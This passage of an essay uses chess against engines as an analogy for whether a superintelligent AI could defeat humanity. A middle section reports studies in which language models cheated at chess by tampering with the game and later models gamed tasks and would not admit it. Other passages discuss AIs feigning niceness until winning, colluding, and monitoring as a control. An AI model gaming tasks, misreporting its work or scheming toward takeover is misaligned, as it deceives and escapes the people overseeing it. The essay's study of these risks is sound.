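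That score is 71%, which corresponds to a rating of 2,321. This rating may be too low because most of the players were aged 12 to 23 and probably stronger than their ratings. Against the titled players, Leela performed at 2,417. Leela Chess Zero's estimated break-even point at this speed is about 2,400 for rook odds and 2,600 for knight odds, though only two of the Jerusalem games were at knight odds. Humans won only when they played almost without error. Stockfish rated every human winner's accuracy at 97% or more, and some players lost with over 90%.

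In blitz the handicaps have to be larger. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 blitz games, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists one winner, Jeffery Xiong, who won 20–14 after several other grandmasters had failed.

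Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected that such games prove nothing because it is too easy to overlook something at that speed. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) conceded that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. The difference is about 600 points at rook odds.

The everyday games on Lichess probably make Leela look stronger than it is, too. Jeremy Gillen, who collected them in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, suspects that people who start winning consistently stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing play on. He also thinks that people copy Leela's fast play and make more mistakes than they would against a human. Neither problem affects the Jerusalem games much, since the organisers fixed the pairings and the players had plenty of time.

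### Fortresses

Stockfish has weaknesses even with all its pieces. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position, called a fortress, in which White has far more material but cannot break through. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, because Black can move the king back and forth forever. Stockfish rates White as winning until its search reaches the draw that the rules declare after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Leela does no better.

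The essay concludes that an AI can defeat humans without being better than them at everything, just as Stockfish beats every human despite this blind spot. That seems right, because the weakness helps only a player who can reach such a position. A reader added that Stockfish's developers know about fortresses but accept a change only if it does well in test games the program plays against itself. According to the reader, detecting fortresses hasn't improved results in those games enough to justify the extra complexity. Still, a fortress lets the weaker side draw, which would be enough in a conflict where humanity needed only to survive.

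### How large a handicap is enough

Even the Leela that volunteers trained for odds games loses with some handicaps. One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat it after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, Leela had only a handful of possible moves, and the reader could check that each was harmless. Miles's claim that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent is therefore false as a general rule. Gillen still recommends a few games against Leela to the many people who feel sure that structural advantages outweigh intelligence in a conflict.

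The winners often needed practice. Smerdon lost his first game against Komodo, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day. If Yudkowsky is right that humanity could not learn from losing to a superintelligence, the result of the first game matters more than the result of the match. The AI might also choose when that game began. On LessWrong, one reader replied to titotal that any AI worthy of the name would act nice until its position was already winning, whereas a chess program has to start from the position it is given.

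People learned by playing how much an extra knight or rook helps against an engine, and experienced players had often guessed wrong. The answer also changed when volunteers trained Leela differently, although the rules and pieces stayed the same. Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, so nobody knows whether humanity's armies and power stations would be as big an advantage as an extra knight or an extra queen.

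## 2022 to 2026: the objection that real conflict is unlike chess

Critics argue that a conflict with an AI would differ from chess in several ways. For example, Stockfish cannot refuse to play or act outside the board, and its rating shows in advance that it is the stronger player. Most of their objections are reasons to be less certain that the AI would win such a conflict. The objection about goals, however, is that there does not have to be a conflict.

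Kraus (2025) also separates these issues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the national-security site Lawfare. Kraus asks how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and separately whether a misaligned AI, one with different goals, would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Kraus thinks the book settles neither question.

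### Fixed rules and an open board

Chess players know every rule and see every piece, so a program can become superhuman by calculation and practice alone. In the real world, much of what matters is unknown until somebody measures it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would run simulations, learn far more than people do from existing data, and design technology that works despite what it still doesn't know. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than humans.

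AI has also done well in games with hidden information. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) lists two among AI's recent achievements: no-limit poker, where players hide their cards, and StarCraft II, a war game in which each side sees only part of the map. Hidden information therefore doesn't necessarily protect the weaker side, and it can favour a player who is better at guessing what the other is hiding. Unknown strategies may also help the smarter side, since nobody can prepare for a weapon they have never imagined. But poker and StarCraft have fixed rules, and a program can practise them as often as its developers like, which an AI could not do with a war against humanity.

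Language models, unlike Stockfish, can sometimes act outside the game. In early 2025 Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told several language models to beat Stockfish. Their study, "Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models", covered hundreds of games per model. Specification gaming means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, both without any hint from the researchers. According to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*, the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers nudged them.

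Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that only o1-preview won by tampering, which it did in 6% of its games. About one in six of its attempts succeeded. Yudkowsky had warned in 2015 that a clever enough program might upset the board, but here the much weaker chess player did so and sometimes won. When players can break a game's rules, skill at the game no longer decides the result. That could help humanity as well as an AI, because people can also act outside the game, for example by cutting the power.

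Later models have also cheated. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) considered the chess test a toy and built eight other settings. In one, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time, Grok 4 the most and two Claude models the least. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and found that this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test had cheated on computer-security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

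In September 2026, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cheated in 18 of 20 games against Stockfish in a test by Goodhart Labs. echohive repeated the test with different software, and the model cheated in three of ten games. With a 95-word appeal to honesty before the task, it cheated in none of ten and lost them all. This is weak evidence that the appeal worked, because even if it had no effect, all three cheats would fall in the group without it about 11% of the time. In October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reported that the same model had run a bot written by humans during a StarCraft tournament. In December, however, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) described a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

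### Chance, chaos and new ideas

Chess has no randomness, and placing a piece slightly off-center on its square doesn't affect the game. In many physical systems, small errors grow until prediction becomes impossible. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this limits what any intelligence can do.

Heninger simplifies pinball to a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d when it hits a disc of radius R. The curve of the disc turns this into an error of at least 2d/R in the direction of the rebound. If the next disc is a distance L away, the ball arrives there off by at least

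(2L/R) × d

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows fivefold at each bounce. An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres after 12 bounces, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger concedes that some people are very good at pinball. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it, so they spend little time in the chaotic part of the table. Readers who discussed *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong took this as a refutation of the wider claim. One pointed out that fast control can replace long-range prediction, as in fusion reactors, which use fast but fairly simple control systems to contain a chaotic plasma. Another remarked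 that an AI would only have to beat humans, not physics.

These replies show that a skilled agent can often work around chaos, but only if it can observe the system and correct it along the way. An AI that released something into the world and could not steer it afterwards would be more like a player watching the ball bounce between the discs.

Chance also makes the winner less predictable, but skill can overcome it if the contest has enough rounds. Suppose one side wins each round with probability 55%, and the rounds are independent. Its probability of winning most of 101 rounds is

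P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k rounds it wins. This comes to about 84%, and for 1,001 rounds the figure is over 99.9%. An observer who could barely call a single round would be almost certain of the overall result. If one battle or one lucky discovery settled the whole conflict, however, the probability would stay at 55%. The calculation also fails if the same piece of luck affects every round, because the rounds are then no longer independent.

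The physicist David Deutsch thinks the future is unpredictable for a different reason. In a talk to Oxford transhumanists, which *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* summarises, he argued that science cannot predict anything whose course depends on new ideas, and that even assigning probabilities is a mistake. The reasoning, which goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper and is given in the forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, is that anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it.

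Yudkowsky reasons the same way about Deep Blue's moves but thinks the outcome can still be predictable. The summary of *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* gives that reply. A supporter of Deutsch objected that chess programs only calculate and don't create knowledge, but granted that Kasparov does create it and would predictably beat an amateur. The supporter argued that such forecasts work because chess is a small and familiar field, and that the less anyone understands how a thinker works, the less they can say about the result.

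This is a good reason to be less confident about a superintelligence, which would be much less familiar than Kasparov, but not to give up forecasting outcomes altogether. In the same talk, Deutsch himself expected well-meaning people to make faster progress than their enemies, without saying what they would discover.

### Long plans and allies

Chess engines win partly by looking further ahead than humans. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that this ability is worth less in the real world, where many people act at once and each is hard to predict. Beyond some point, they say, even a brilliant planner does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or bridge design, and to be much more useful as an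 engineer than as a chief executive.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, though the executives earned three times as much. They conclude that leadership depends less on cognitive ability. But in the same data, chief executives' average score rises with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.7 in the largest. The data also compare humans with other humans, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside that range.

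Barak and Edelman also argue that humans would not face an AI unaided, because they would have AI tools of their own. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI. Both companies could use the same tools, so the AI company's advantage would have to come from planning, which they think brings diminishing returns. If they are right, humans are in a much better position than an amateur playing Stockfish without help.

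The 2022 essay described reinforcement learning as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That part of its evidence is now dated, because developers have since used reinforcement learning widely to train reasoning models. But much of that training uses mathematics and programming problems, whose answers are easy to grade, so this doesn't show that AI is equally good at plans that take years to judge.

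Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect AI allies to save humanity. In the book's online material, they argue that people would not know how to keep AIs on their side, and that the AIs could cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus replies that aligning AI may be easier than they think, and that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The disagreement about who would win therefore depends partly on a separate disagreement about what goals AIs would have.

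Kraus also doubts the book's story of Sable, an AI that overcomes a series of obstacles on its way to taking over the world. If such a plan has ten steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 35% of the time. If the AI can retry each failed step once without anyone noticing, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan works 90% of the time. Kraus suggests tighter security at laboratories and AI companies, and cheap language models that constantly read what more capable AIs write. These measures would make each step harder, and monitoring could also alert people to the plan when a step fails.

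### Whether the AI is trying to win

A chess program's aim is known, and the rules set it against the opponent's, whereas an AI's aim is in dispute. A LessWrong post called "Chess bots do not have goals" argues that even the chess program is a poor example of something that wants to win. Assuming that the program is trying to win predicts its moves on the board very well, but it takes none of the many actions off the board that would help it win. The author says this is not for lack of intelligence, and concludes that training an AI to win in a narrow setting does not give it a desire to win in the world.

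A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem*, the introduction that the post criticises, answered that nobody at MIRI expects chess programs to become dangerous. Chess was an example for readers who doubt that AI can surpass humans at a mental task or pursue one result through a long game. The employee argued that chess programs do pursue goals and are safe because they can do so little. Someone could list every move a chess program might output and check that none would kill anyone, but couldn't make such a list for an AI that writes emails and computer code.

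The cheating studies suggest that a language model trying to win can go beyond the legal moves, which Stockfish never does. They do not show that a model has a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival. GPT-6 Astra lost ten times without cheating, which is weak evidence that a short appeal can be enough to make a model accept losing.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument that AIs would develop dangerous goals partly on evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but left them craving ice cream. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, test the result and change it. If developers can use those abilities to give AIs harmless goals, the prediction that a stronger player wins will still be correct, but it won't apply because AIs and humans won't be in conflict.

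### Whether strength has a single scale

Elo ratings rank all chess players on a single scale. There may be no such scale for ability in general, since one mind can be better at mathematics and another at persuasion, and a strategy that beats one opponent may lose to another. On this view, "smarter than humanity" may not identify a stronger player.

Yudkowsky mocks a crude version of this idea in "The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect", a short story from November 2025. Mr. Humman, an amateur, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. A woman called Tessa tells him he would need a rating of 2,330 to have that chance. Humman answers that no number can sum up a player, because some are better at one tactic and some at another. He loses and attributes the result to luck.

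Tessa replies that Elo ratings require only that if one player usually beats a second, who usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third as well. They don't require a single number inside anyone's head. Chess didn't have to work this way, but it mostly does. If someone compared the moves that two players of very different strength would make in every position, the stronger player's move would be better in most positions and the weaker player's in a few.

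In the story, Humman also offers to team up with the master so that each can cover the other's weaknesses. Tessa explains that the master would need longer to ask Humman a question than to answer it alone. If the same were true of humans and their AI tools, the human chief executive in Barak and Edelman's example might only slow the company down.

One reader of the story objected that Tessa assumes some moves are simply better than others, when a move might work against cautious players and fail against aggressive ones. Czarnecki and colleagues studied such patterns and proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last, as in rock-paper-scissors. The proof relies on players being able to send signals through their early moves, before the result is settled. Two strategies can use these signals to identify each other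 and then win or lose in any chosen pattern. Such strategies are poor at winning, and hardly anyone would play them.

Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that, among good strategies, the cycles shrink as skill rises. They compare the shape to a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the tip, and found it in all nine games they examined. This supports Yudkowsky on chess. Differences in style matter between players of similar strength, but they rarely save a much weaker player.

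The "real world games" in their title, however, are games such as Go and StarCraft, which people play because they can get better with practice. Hardly anyone plays rock-paper-scissors as a test of skill, so a collection of popular games was likely to favour those in which skill counts, whereas nobody selected war or politics for that property. The nine games were also symmetrical contests in which one side's gain was the other's loss, but humans and an AI would start with different resources and might both gain from avoiding a fight. An AI far ahead of humans in programming but behind them in running factories would be the stronger player only if programming decided the conflict.
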